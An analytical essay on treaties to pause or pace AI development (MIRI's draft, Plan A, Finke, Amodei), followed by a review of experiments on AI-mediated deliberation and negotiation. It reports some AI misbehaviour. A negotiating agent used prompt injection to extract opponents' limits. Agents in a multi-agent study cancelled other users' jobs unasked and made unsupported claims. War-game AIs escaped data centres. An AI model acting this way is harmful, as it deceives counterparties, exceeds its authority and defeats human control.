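A limit on the computing power used for training is among the triggers that inspectors can most easily verify. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent superintelligence for now, uses fixed training thresholds in its draft treaty, described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Above one of these thresholds, a developer would have to report its code, data and planned computing power to an international body, which could pause the run. Such a limit may fail to catch a dangerous model, because better algorithms could let a model trained below the limit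 trigger an intelligence explosion. Companies would also have a strong incentive to keep their training runs just below it.

MacAskill's expert panel is one of the more accurate options, because it can weigh evidence that nobody thought to put in a treaty. But governments may not accept its answer. Finke notes that they could disagree with an expert council about which risks matter or how cautious to be, and might refuse to join because they see the council as a limit on their sovereignty. The Iranian case suggests that a panel may never meet if the parties have to appoint it after the trigger, so its members should be in place years earlier, and each should stay until the parties agree on a successor.

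The rule for handling disagreements may matter more than the choice of judge. MIRI's draft requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve a large training run, so a dispute stops the run. Under Resolution 2231, a dispute brought the sanctions back. Under the nuclear accident convention, a dispute leaves the country that had the accident free to say nothing. For AI, one workable compromise would let any major party call the convention alone, but let the panel decide on any pause longer than a few weeks. A country that feared a secret breakthrough could then at least force a meeting.

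### False alarms and missed ones

A reader of MacAskill's note on the Effective Altruism Forum points out that the note doesn't cover what happens if no intelligence explosion comes. The panel might declare one because AI had passed a benchmark, even though progress was not accelerating. Or everyone might wait for a dramatic moment and neglect dangers that build up gradually. The same reader sees one advantage in this uncertainty, since countries may promise more if they never expect to have to keep their promises.

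How cautious the panel should be depends on the relative costs. Suppose that missing a real explosion would do *k* times as much harm as a false alarm. The panel should then declare one as soon as it thinks the chance is above

1 / (1 + *k*)

If a missed alarm is ten times as bad as a false one, the panel should act when the probability reaches about 9%. Most alarms declared at that probability would be false, and governments would have to accept this in advance. After two or three unnecessary pauses, they might ignore further alarms. False alarms are easier to tolerate when the pause is short, which is a good argument for MacAskill's single month. An automatic pause of a year would make the panel much more reluctant to act.

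Missed alarms are harder to prevent, because the evidence will probably appear first inside a company. A panel that saw only public benchmarks would be in Sweden's position in April 1986, inferring from fallout that something had happened. It would need access to unreleased models and to measures of how much AI is speeding up a company's research. Protecting employees who report that their company has ignored a threshold would also help.

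A fixed date is a simple safeguard against a missed trigger. The treaty could require the convention to meet on that date or when the panel declares the threshold crossed, whichever comes first. The ozone negotiators had a target year and kept to it without waiting for scientists to determine the cause of the Antarctic ozone loss.

### Automatic start or fresh consent

Requiring fresh consent is safer for governments that worry about being trapped, but it moves the first stage back into the period when time is shortest and lets each country decide again after learning whether it is ahead. An automatic start avoids both problems, as long as it needs nothing more from the countries that might object. Snapback could restore sanctions because national governments already had the laws and officials to apply them, but it could not make Russia help appoint a panel.

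Each country would need three things for an AI pause: a law that lets its government order companies to stop, inspectors who know where the large data centres are, and money to run the convention. Without such a law, an American president's promise to pause would be worth little, since a successor could withdraw it and companies could challenge the order in court. Governments could make these preparations years ahead, without knowing when the threshold will be reached. They could also promise to apply the temporary rules provisionally from the day of the trigger, as some did in 1986, instead of waiting for every parliament to ratify.

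The rules for ending the pause need as much care as the rules for starting it. MacAskill allows for an extension but doesn't say who would grant it. If the pause lapses after a month unless everyone votes to continue, the leading country can end it by voting no. If it continues until everyone votes to resume, a country that is behind can prolong it indefinitely by voting no. Resolution 2231 shows that the wording of such a vote can decide which side has the veto. A country that expects to lead will want the pause to lapse, so an automatic measure that the United States would sign today is likely to be short.

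## Worked proposals: slowing AI during the first stage

A temporary agreement that slows AI creates time for the negotiation that follows it. If progress runs at a third of its natural speed, a one-year takeoff lasts three years. To fit a typical three-year second stage into a six-month takeoff, governments would have to hold progress to a sixth of its natural speed. For a two-year takeoff, holding it to two-thirds would be enough.

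*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter from AI company employees to the US government, called for tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The employees want the government to have the option of slowing AI. Other proposals go further and specify what to limit and for how long.

### Plan A, from 2029 to 2040

The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, which came out earlier the same month. It tells a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is to spread the development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

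In the scenario, AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, and in 2029 the United States offers China a joint system of regulation. China accepts partly because it is losing the race and would welcome an enforced tie. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but speaks only for himself, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the two governments would take control of chips. Few companies design or make AI chips, so auditors could watch the factories and ensure chips go only to licensed customers. Investigators would trace existing chips through sales records and look for data centres that use as much electricity as a city. The chips would then move to sites that both countries can inspect. Training stops for about six months in 2029 while engineers set up the monitoring.

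In the early 2030s companies resume training stronger models, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Companies must publish their research methods, though not the models, so that rivals can catch up and outsiders can spot dangerous work. In the mid-2030s the two countries halt again, when AI is about as good as the top human experts. Huge numbers of these systems, held in data centres designed to stop them escaping, then work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. Around 2040, once researchers trust the results, governments give AI the final say over decisions such as nuclear launches, and superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

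Eleven years would be enough for most of the constitutional negotiations in Zulueta-Fülscher's survey, since 20 of the 27 attempts finished within ten years. But it is unclear what governments would negotiate in Plan A. Each country regulates its own companies and can see the other's research. If American officials dislike what a Chinese company is doing, they argue, bargain and threaten. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the scenario has no procedure for settling such disputes, even though each government could by then cripple the other's economy.

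In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo says he expects the process to be messy and perhaps to become more formal with time. He compares it to the constant contact between American and Soviet officials during the Second World War. That precedent is encouraging only for a first stage, because the allies fell out soon after they won. Plan A is mainly a design for a long first stage. The halt in the mid-2030s would be the natural time to negotiate lasting terms, but the plan does not include that negotiation.

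Writing out a scenario in this detail is good for finding steps that don't fit together, but it can't show how likely the steps are, because its authors chose them. Plan A assumes that the United States makes good decisions, while other countries are meant to behave realistically. Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, complains that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism, according to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Its authors put the chance of Plan A or something similar at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo cites a risk of total catastrophe of about 15% even if it happens.

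The AI Futures Project has also run about a hundred war games, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In about ten, the United States and China had already agreed in principle to something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. The players were mostly guessing about a situation nobody has experienced, so the results reflect what they find plausible and are weak evidence of the real odds.

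### Why a decade or two, but not indefinitely

Alexander gives several reasons for a time limit. One is that agreements between rivals break down. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last treaty expired in 2026. Another is that each extra year of delay brings some risk of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that advanced AI might have helped to prevent.

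Hidden chips also limit the slowdown. The scenario estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage.

Better technology also makes small projects more dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After ten years at that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about two. A project with 1.5% of a country's chips could match the country's original capacity in just under four years. The paper's estimate of more than a decade therefore seems to require algorithms to improve much more slowly while the deal lasts.

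They considered a complete shutdown, which they call Plan S. *Executive summary*, an unofficial summary of the scenario, quotes their view that even a well-run shutdown could plausibly collapse within about a decade. They would rather use the time to build moderately capable AI that can help with safety research. Kokotajlo says ten years is a round number close to the best length for the slowdown in the group's modelling, though he did not remember the exact result. He would extend it if alignment went badly or the public found the changes too chaotic, and shorten it if the deal looked likely to collapse.

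### Finke's five years

In July 2026, Finke published a design for an explicitly two-stage agreement. It would immediately limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. The agreement would postpone only the conditions for relaxing this limit, whereas the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer postponed the limits themselves. A new organisation would have five years to propose the conditions, which would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The member governments would then decide whether to accept them. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

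Finke does not derive the five-year term or the two-year extension. The general argument for a fixed period is that everyone can tell when it is over and that many treaties have one. But the arms treaties in Finke's survey had longer terms. START's was 15 years and New START's was 10, each with a possible five-year extension. A shorter term makes sense for a faster technology, and it may be long enough for a negotiation. Of the 27 constitutional attempts, 16 finished within five calendar years and 18 within seven, so a third would have missed even the extended deadline.

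Finke also lets a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a number with a clearer basis. Suppose a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members who gave notice at that point could still stay ahead. The notice period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

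The design has two weaknesses as a way to gain time. The agreement ends unless its members agree to continue, so a country that expects to win a race can stall for five years and then refuse an extension. Better algorithms would also make the limit less effective. If they became three times as efficient each year, a model trained at the same limit five years later would be as capable as one that needed 243 times as much computation at the start. Finke accepts that AI would keep improving, but that much improvement could end the first stage's protection before the five years are up.

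### The MIRI draft and its staged start

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, would restrict research as well as training for this reason. Their draft of November 2025 bans training runs above 10^24 operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller ones unrestricted. Companies have already exceeded the upper limit: DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Anyone with more than 16 leading chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check the research ban through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. They would have relatively few people to watch, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to do such research.

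The ban has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a record of success over several years, experts agree that their methods work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse are in place. They also suggest requiring an internationally monitored AI project. Meeting these conditions could take decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

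They admit that governments do not yet want such an agreement, so they propose introducing it in stages. Countries would start with transparency and other confidence-building measures, then work up to the full limits, as they have often done in arms control. This makes it easier to begin, but the early steps do little to slow AI, so if reaching the full limits takes three years, AI will keep advancing at close to full speed during that time.

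The draft has the dispute procedure that Plan A lacks. An accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the agreement's council calls for an inspection, the country must open the site within 24 hours. But the council decides on inspections by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. The other could then take what the draft calls "protective actions," which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware.

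### Amodei's 60 to 90 days

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much milder limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. He outlined American legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

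The wait would interrupt the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, because a model cannot speed up work on its successor until it is allowed to take part. But each wait is far too short for a negotiation. A second stage typically takes three years, and adding that much time would require 12 to 18 waits. A fast takeoff may not include that many generations of models. If Chinese companies did not wait too, a seven-month American lead would disappear during the third or fourth wait.

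A domestic rule may be more useful as a step toward an international first stage. Kokotajlo now wishes that Plan A had begun with American regulation, because China would take an offer more seriously from a country that had already restrained its own companies. One of his ideas is to make companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, compared with perhaps half today. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. A two-year takeoff would then last from two years and eight months to four years, which might leave time for a second stage, but a six-month takeoff would still last a year at most.

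| Proposal | What it limits | Length | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Capability, through control of chips and shared research | About 11 years | AI that researchers trust |
| Finke | Computing power for training | 5 years, perhaps 7 | Agreed conditions, or expiry |
| Scher and colleagues | Training and research | Possibly decades | Evidence that superintelligence would be safe |
| Amodei | Use of a much stronger model to build the next | 60 to 90 days each time | Automatically |

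### What happens if the warning comes too late

Governments cannot start an inspected slowdown on the day they agree to it. *Introducing Plan A* puts the monitoring technology one to two years away. Kokotajlo thinks a crash programme could have new, transparent data centres working in 6 to 18 months. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives a more cautious estimate, that countries could verify how data centres are used "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. They would need to install special hardware and build a data centre that both sides trust to check sensitive information without revealing it.

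Testing takes time too, because each side will assume the other is trying to cheat. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for a team of testers who try to defeat the equipment and publish what they find, including the failures. Money is a smaller obstacle. Plan A estimates that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add 1% or less to the price of a new data centre.

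If work on the equipment began only at the start of a six-month takeoff, an 18-month programme would have to finish in a third of the time just to be ready by the end. Kokotajlo's fallback is to switch the chips off. Inspectors could visit the data centres and touch the machines to check that they were cold. This needs no new technology, but businesses and the public would lose the AI services they rely on, and the loss would grow as the economy came to depend on them. Governments would probably want to exempt hospitals, banks and armies, but without the equipment nobody could verify that the exempt chips were not training new models.

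Inspectors would also need a reliable list of chips. Smuggling has made such a list harder to compile, because the Chinese government may not know where all the chips in China are. Even if it wanted a deal, it might not be able to prove that it wasn't hiding any.

The equipment may already be late. Equipment ordered in December 2026 would arrive in December 2027 at the earliest, and in December 2028 if the order took two years. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI that can do all AI research without people will arrive in 2027, before the deal in Plan A begins. Kokotajlo accepts that a breakthrough could come while diplomats are talking, which is another of his reasons for regulating at home first.

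In the war games, players often agreed to a global shutdown, typically after an incident such as an AI escaping from a data centre, but by then it was usually too late. An emergency may therefore create the political will for a first stage when a first stage can no longer work. Governments can reduce that risk without a treaty by paying for the equipment now and requiring it in new data centres.

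### Objections and replies

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is worth taking seriously because large companies can afford expensive tests and inspectors more easily than small ones. It is less convincing against Plan A, which would make the leading companies publish their methods and let competitors catch up. Plan A predicts that those companies will fight it. The greatest risk it identifies, however, is that regulators will wrongly approve a dangerous system, perhaps because a company has misled them. The hope is that rivals and independent scientists would notice the danger in the published research.

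Countries other than the United States and China could slow down the first stage. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and others in the chip supply chain would bargain for security guarantees, exemptions and a share of the profits. Kokotajlo expects most major countries to join within a year or two in return for benefits. That is possible but would be quick for a negotiation with so many parties.

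Some people fear that a secret project could use hidden computing power. Kokotajlo replies that if such a project could reach superintelligence in two years with 1% of the chips, then without a deal, the companies that have the rest could do it in a few months. This is a good argument for wanting an agreement, but it doesn't make the agreement more likely to hold. If small projects are that dangerous, a ten-year first stage is too long.

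Slowing AI also means giving up some of its benefits. Scher and colleagues accept this but would keep existing AI available. Plan A answers that its slowdown would still transform the economy, which grows by about 85% in 2032–33 in its scenario. Mowshowitz finds the plan's economic forecasts too optimistic but thinks it could survive much lower growth. He also concedes that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming soon should oppose the plan, since the sacrifice would then achieve very little. Nate Soares of MIRI, by contrast, expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers, and thinks Plan A's best hope is to produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop altogether.

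The hardest problem for a two-stage settlement is the race that could follow if the deal ended. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson points out that countries would keep building data centres during the slowdown, so an intelligence explosion afterwards could be ten times faster. He adds that a country could also immediately gain a large advantage by using all the published techniques that regulators had banned. Kokotajlo gives the example of a company that is a year from superintelligence in 2029 but might be only a month away if the deal collapsed in 2033.

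Plan A proposes destroying the new computing power if the deal ends. Each country could hold codes that the other's chips need to run. China might also build its data centres in Canada, and the United States might build its own in Mongolia, so that each side could seize the other's with less risk of a wider war. But destroying a rival's data centres would invite it to do the same, which would do enormous damage to both economies. Kokotajlo admits that governments might not dare, especially if superintelligence seemed likely to be safe. He thinks the world would still be better off than without a deal, because it would have had several more years to study AI.

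Davidson would instead restrict new data centres and let software improve. If talks then failed, companies would still have to build the computing power for a race, which takes months at best. Kokotajlo calls this reasonable but prefers his own version, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and safer methods may need extra computing power. Davidson's version would give governments that expect a difficult second stage a better chance of resuming talks before someone won the race.

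## Experiments: whether AI can speed up deliberation and negotiation

Besides slowing AI to give negotiators more time, it might be possible to use AI to speed up the negotiation itself. MacAskill's one-month convention depends on this speedup. In experiments and pilots, AI has sorted tens of thousands of opinions in hours and has taken seconds to write compromises that ordinary people liked. These studies provide no evidence that AI can speed up an election or win the consent of a suspicious government, and waiting for elections and consent took up much of the time in Iraq and Nepal.

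### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator built at Google DeepMind. It works like a human mediator who talks to each party in private and then proposes something they might all accept. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

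Groups usually had five members. Each person spent five minutes writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then wrote many possible statements for the whole group. A second model, trained on rankings by earlier participants, used each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the statements. The system combined these predicted rankings in a simulated election, using a voting rule that stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote.

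The participants then ranked the leading candidates themselves and wrote private criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to write new candidates and ran the election again. After a second vote, participants chose the revised winner over the first about two-thirds of the time. One question took about 15 minutes.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that the simulated election contributed most to the result. The paper says the election uses rankings because a system that weighs how strongly people feel rewards anyone who exaggerates, and rankings leave less room for that.

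### How much agreement it produced

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, most of them recruited online. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators received training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were amateurs, and this comparison left out the round of criticism, so the result doesn't show how the machine would do against an experienced diplomat.

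The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A four-to-one split, for example, scores 60 points. In the main experiments, with 1,692 people, mediation raised the score by about eight points. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 23% to 39%. People who only read one another's opinions did not move closer together, so the mediation mattered. But groups converged similarly when they preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that the procedure may have contributed more than the AI.

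Tessler and colleagues also ran a small online citizens' assembly, with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. It met for three one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them. For instance, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit did not shift. The disputes that hold up constitutions, such as where to draw provincial boundaries, are probably more like Brexit, because people have already taken sides.

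The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. This saves little time in a 15-minute round, because participants spend most of the round reading and writing. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on letting AI representatives deliberate for people, identifies human attention as the limit. An AI mediator could handle hundreds or thousands of opinions, but each person must still read, write and return as the discussion continues.

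### Criticism since 2024

Some critics doubt that a mediator should aim for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe (2025) that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation, and that a system built to maximise it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández points out that the training data, the target and the voting rule all reflect assumptions about what deliberation is for.

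That last objection has practical consequences for a political settlement. In the groups that disagreed, about 29% of participants held the minority view, and the machine's first statements gave that view a weight of 29%. After the round of criticism, the weight rose to 36%. The machine's designers could raise or lower this figure by changing the voting rule. Parties to a constitutional negotiation are often fighting about how much weight a minority should have, so they would fight about the voting rule too.

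People may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They didn't see any AI-written statements and might have become more willing after trying the process, but a settlement needs people to join before they have tried it.

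### AI agents as negotiators

While the Habermas Machine mediates between people, AI agents in other experiments bargain on their behalf. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which 253 people wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on the same small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and faced every other agent. They negotiated the price of a chair, the terms of a rental contract and a job offer. The competition produced more than 180,000 negotiations, according to Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

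The organisers scored agents on how much they won for themselves, how much value they created for both sides, how few turns they took and what impression they left. Friendly agents won less per deal but reached deals more often, which raised their overall results in the rental and job negotiations. Domineering agents won more per deal but created less value for both sides. Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side will keep negotiating however badly the other treats it.

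The overall winner succeeded because it prepared. Its instructions required it to work out its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before making an offer, and to keep that analysis hidden. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, among the highest rates in the competition. Even when the stakes were a chair, a flat or a job, it failed to reach a deal about a fifth of the time, though walking away is sometimes the right choice.

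The agent that won the most for itself used prompt injection, inserting commands into its messages that got opposing agents to reveal their bargaining positions. This would be hard to do to a person. Opponents rated the agent among the worst 4% to deal with. A government would be better off with no agent than with one that reveals the least the government would accept.

People also limit how much AI agents can help them by overriding their suggestions. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, with an AI that could advise them, coach them or negotiate for them. The AI's proposals created more value for the group than the players' own. But when it only advised or coached, players often changed or ignored its suggestions and ended up trading much as they would have without it. There was only suggestive evidence that individuals did better when the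 AI acted alone. A government could not let an AI negotiate a constitution this way, since leaders and voters are supposed to filter the proposals.

Delegating negotiation to AI agents has its own risks. Stanford HAI's *The art of the automated negotiation* describes an agent with a $500 budget that agreed to pay $900 for a phone. It also reports that buyers with the weaker agent tended to pay about 2% more.

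### AI in public consultations

Governments have already used AI to read public submissions, with large savings. The British tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, at a cost of £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The government advertises that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of human reviewers 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favors Consult because it had two chances to match. But Consult still did slightly better on a standard measure of agreement from 0 to 1, scoring 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, compared with 0.74 between the groups themselves.

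| Consultation | Amount of material | Time with AI | Time without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water industry review | More than 50,000 responses | 2 hours, plus 22 hours of checking | Not measured |
| UK transport department | Up to 100,000 or more responses each | Hours | Several months |
| Greater Cambridge planning pilot | Not published | 16 minutes | 18.5 hours |

The transport figures come from Horton (2026), *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload*, and the Cambridge figures come from *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a post by the British housing ministry (MHCLG). The transport department still has people review the themes, which takes one to five hours per question. Highways Magazine quotes the department's estimate that the tool has saved about 15,000 hours. The estimate compares the tool with a rigorous manual analysis of every response,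 which busy officials might never have done.

At Consult's rate, sorting the two million submissions to South Africa's constitutional assembly would take 80 hours and cost about £10,000. Checking the results would take 880 hours, or a week's work for 22 people. AI could therefore remove most of the clerical work from even a very large consultation, but it would not have replaced the months the assembly spent explaining the choices and encouraging people to write in.

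None of these consultations was binding. The government credits Consult with helping to speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator, but ministers made that decision. The figures for the transport and planning tools measure officials' time and don't show that any decision came sooner. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* examines 50 uses of AI in 22 countries and concludes that AI cannot fix the weak connection between consultations and decisions. In an OECD survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation.

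Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that summarising also involves choosing what to leave out. In Nepal, groups in the southern plains were a minority nationally, but they could help close the main border crossings. A summary that reduced their objections to one theme among thirty could have been accurate but still misled the drafters about what would happen next.

So far, the widespread uses of AI in citizen participation are sorting responses, answering questions and translating, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026). Some governments want to go further. In August 2026, a Hungarian government commissioner announced Közhang, a platform meant to shape people's opinions into a common position, perhaps with the help of AI. It was still a plan when Frank reported on it in *Nemzeti konzultáció helyett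 az AI alakíthatja majd a közös álláspontot* (2026).

### Persuasion

An AI that helps people change their minds can also manipulate them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that a conversation with an AI moved voters' preferences more than video advertisements usually do.

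Tessler and colleagues looked for this problem in their citizens' assembly and found that groups did not move further towards a position when the machine's statements leaned that way, so bias in the model probably doesn't explain the shifts. But the developers of that system were trying to be fair. In a real settlement, a party that gains from delay could use the same technology to turn the public against a draft, and its rivals would respond by using it too. AI persuasion could therefore slow the search for consent as easily as speed it up.

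### One agent for everyone, or one each

Rival governments would probably each bring their own AI to negotiations. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what can go wrong with separate agents, though on much more modest tasks. It compared a single agent serving every user with a team of agents, one per user, in 77 scenarios covering shared computing budgets, a queue for merging software changes, appointments at a full clinic, and group orders and bookings.

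Teams of agents generally did worse than a single agent, even when they could message one another. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a team sharing a computing budget achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent. When a group order or booking depended on one person's special request, the single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the team did.

The reasons varied. In the computing task, agents became passive as teams grew. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. OpenAI's models and the Chinese model Qwen repeatedly cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, which Opus 5 never did. When handling group orders and bookings, Claude agents made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the runs, according to an AI judge whose verdicts the researchers did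 not check against human judgments.

Simple fixes often worked. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the single agent. In the computing task, adding a lead agent helped, and for group bookings it was better to block an agent from checking out until it had read its messages. Paliskara and colleagues warn that a lead won't always be available. Two governments could appoint one only by agreeing on a neutral chair, which would itself take negotiation. The agents in these tests also had no reason to stall or deceive, whereas governments might instruct theirs to do both.

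### What AI could shorten, step by step

The legal scholars Albert and Frazier argue that constitution-making is a series of steps that need different amounts of public participation, and that AI could prudently help with some of these steps. The table applies this idea to a two-stage settlement.

| Step | Closest evidence | Can AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting views | Tools that sort tens of thousands of responses | Yes, for the analysis |
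| Drafting | Group statements of about 126 words | Yes for short texts, probably for legal ones |
| Finding compromises | Groups of five strangers, and simple trades between agents | Perhaps |
| Consulting constituents | Opinion shifts after an hour of mediated discussion | Perhaps |
| Ratifying | None in these experiments | Not tested |
| Building trust | None in these experiments | Not tested |

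AI drafting would save less time than one might expect, because even a finished draft may have to wait for political agreement, as in Somalia. A constitution is much longer than a group statement and its clauses have to fit together, but current models could plausibly produce a competent draft in a day.

AI might help most by finding compromises. Negotiators can overlook a trade that would suit everyone, and an AI could search thousands of possible packages for one. It could also help when each side hides the least it would accept. If both sides trusted an AI mediator and told it their limits in confidence, it could announce whether a deal was possible without revealing either limit. That would help with private information, one of Fearon's two causes of failed bargains, but not with the other, the commitment problem.

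Consulting constituents takes longer than consulting negotiators. An AI that answered questions about federalism might have helped Iraq's Sunni Arab leaders win over their supporters. An hour of mediation changed some British people's opinions, but it is unclear whether it would change the opinions of people who fear for their safety.

Governments can already ratify quickly. Kazakhstan scheduled a referendum on a new constitution for 15 March 2026. ODIHR (2026), the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, met people there who worried that voters had too little time to understand such extensive changes. AI could explain a draft to voters, which might make a short campaign more defensible, but opponents also need time to organise and courts to hear challenges.

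Trust probably depends most on the passage of time. AI could make monitoring cheaper and more thorough, but if one party promises to do something in a year, the others must still wait a year to see whether it does.

A simple formula shows how much these slow steps matter. If a second stage would take *T* months, and AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *k* times faster, the new length is

*T* × (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

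Nepal's committees wrote most of their chapters in about twenty months, roughly a fifth of the time between the interim constitution and the final one. In South Africa, drafting and bargaining, including the public consultation and the last-minute concessions, took about three-fifths of the second stage. If we use those fractions as a low and a high guess for *f* and assume that AI makes the work ten times faster, a three-year second stage would shrink to between 17 and 30 months. The high guess is generous because it assumes that AI could also cut the delay caused by the South African parties' reluctance to make concessions to a tenth.

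Saving six to nineteen months would help. In a two-year takeoff, cutting nineteen months from a three-year second stage would leave seven months to agree and start the temporary rules. In a six-month takeoff, even that saving would be far too little. To fit the second stage into six months, AI would have to make about 93% of the work ten times faster.

### How far the experiments are from a constitutional bargain

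The people in these studies had little to lose. Someone could endorse a group statement about the voting age without giving anything up, and could still disagree with it later. Tessler and colleagues also vetted their questions to avoid provoking offensive comments, whereas a constitutional convention is meant to settle the questions that provoke people most.

The participants were also willing strangers who commanded no armies, had lost no relatives in the dispute and had no supporters to answer to. The Habermas Machine relies on people writing what they think. A negotiator who knew how it worked could describe a more extreme position to try to pull the compromise that way. The ranking rule makes it harder to gain by exaggerating how strongly one feels, but it can't detect an invented opinion.

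A group of five can also outvote one of its members. The simulated election doesn't work between two governments that rank the options in opposite orders, because no ranking rule can then choose an option without a tie-break. The mediator would have to find an option that both governments preferred to no deal, and there may not be one.

Participants in the experiments also used whatever AI the researchers gave them. Neither the United States nor China would accept the other's model as mediator without proof that it wasn't secretly favouring its maker, and nobody can yet give that proof reliably. If each government used its own AI instead, the one with the better model would have an advantage in the negotiations. The 2% that shoppers lost to stronger agents is a small sum on a phone, but a similar disadvantage would be a bad start for a treaty between equals. China's best models trail the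 American ones, so it would have a reason to keep AI out of the talks altogether.

### Stronger AI at the threshold

Defenders of AI-assisted deliberation can fairly reply that the AI available when an intelligence explosion begins would be far stronger than the models in these experiments. The Habermas Machine ran on Chinchilla, a model from 2022, and the MIT competition used a small model from 2024. Both are primitive by the standards of late 2026. A system that matched the best human diplomats, lawyers and economists, and could run thousands of conversations at once, might find deals nobody today would think of. It might also give every citizen a capable adviser, which would cut the time people need to understand a draft.

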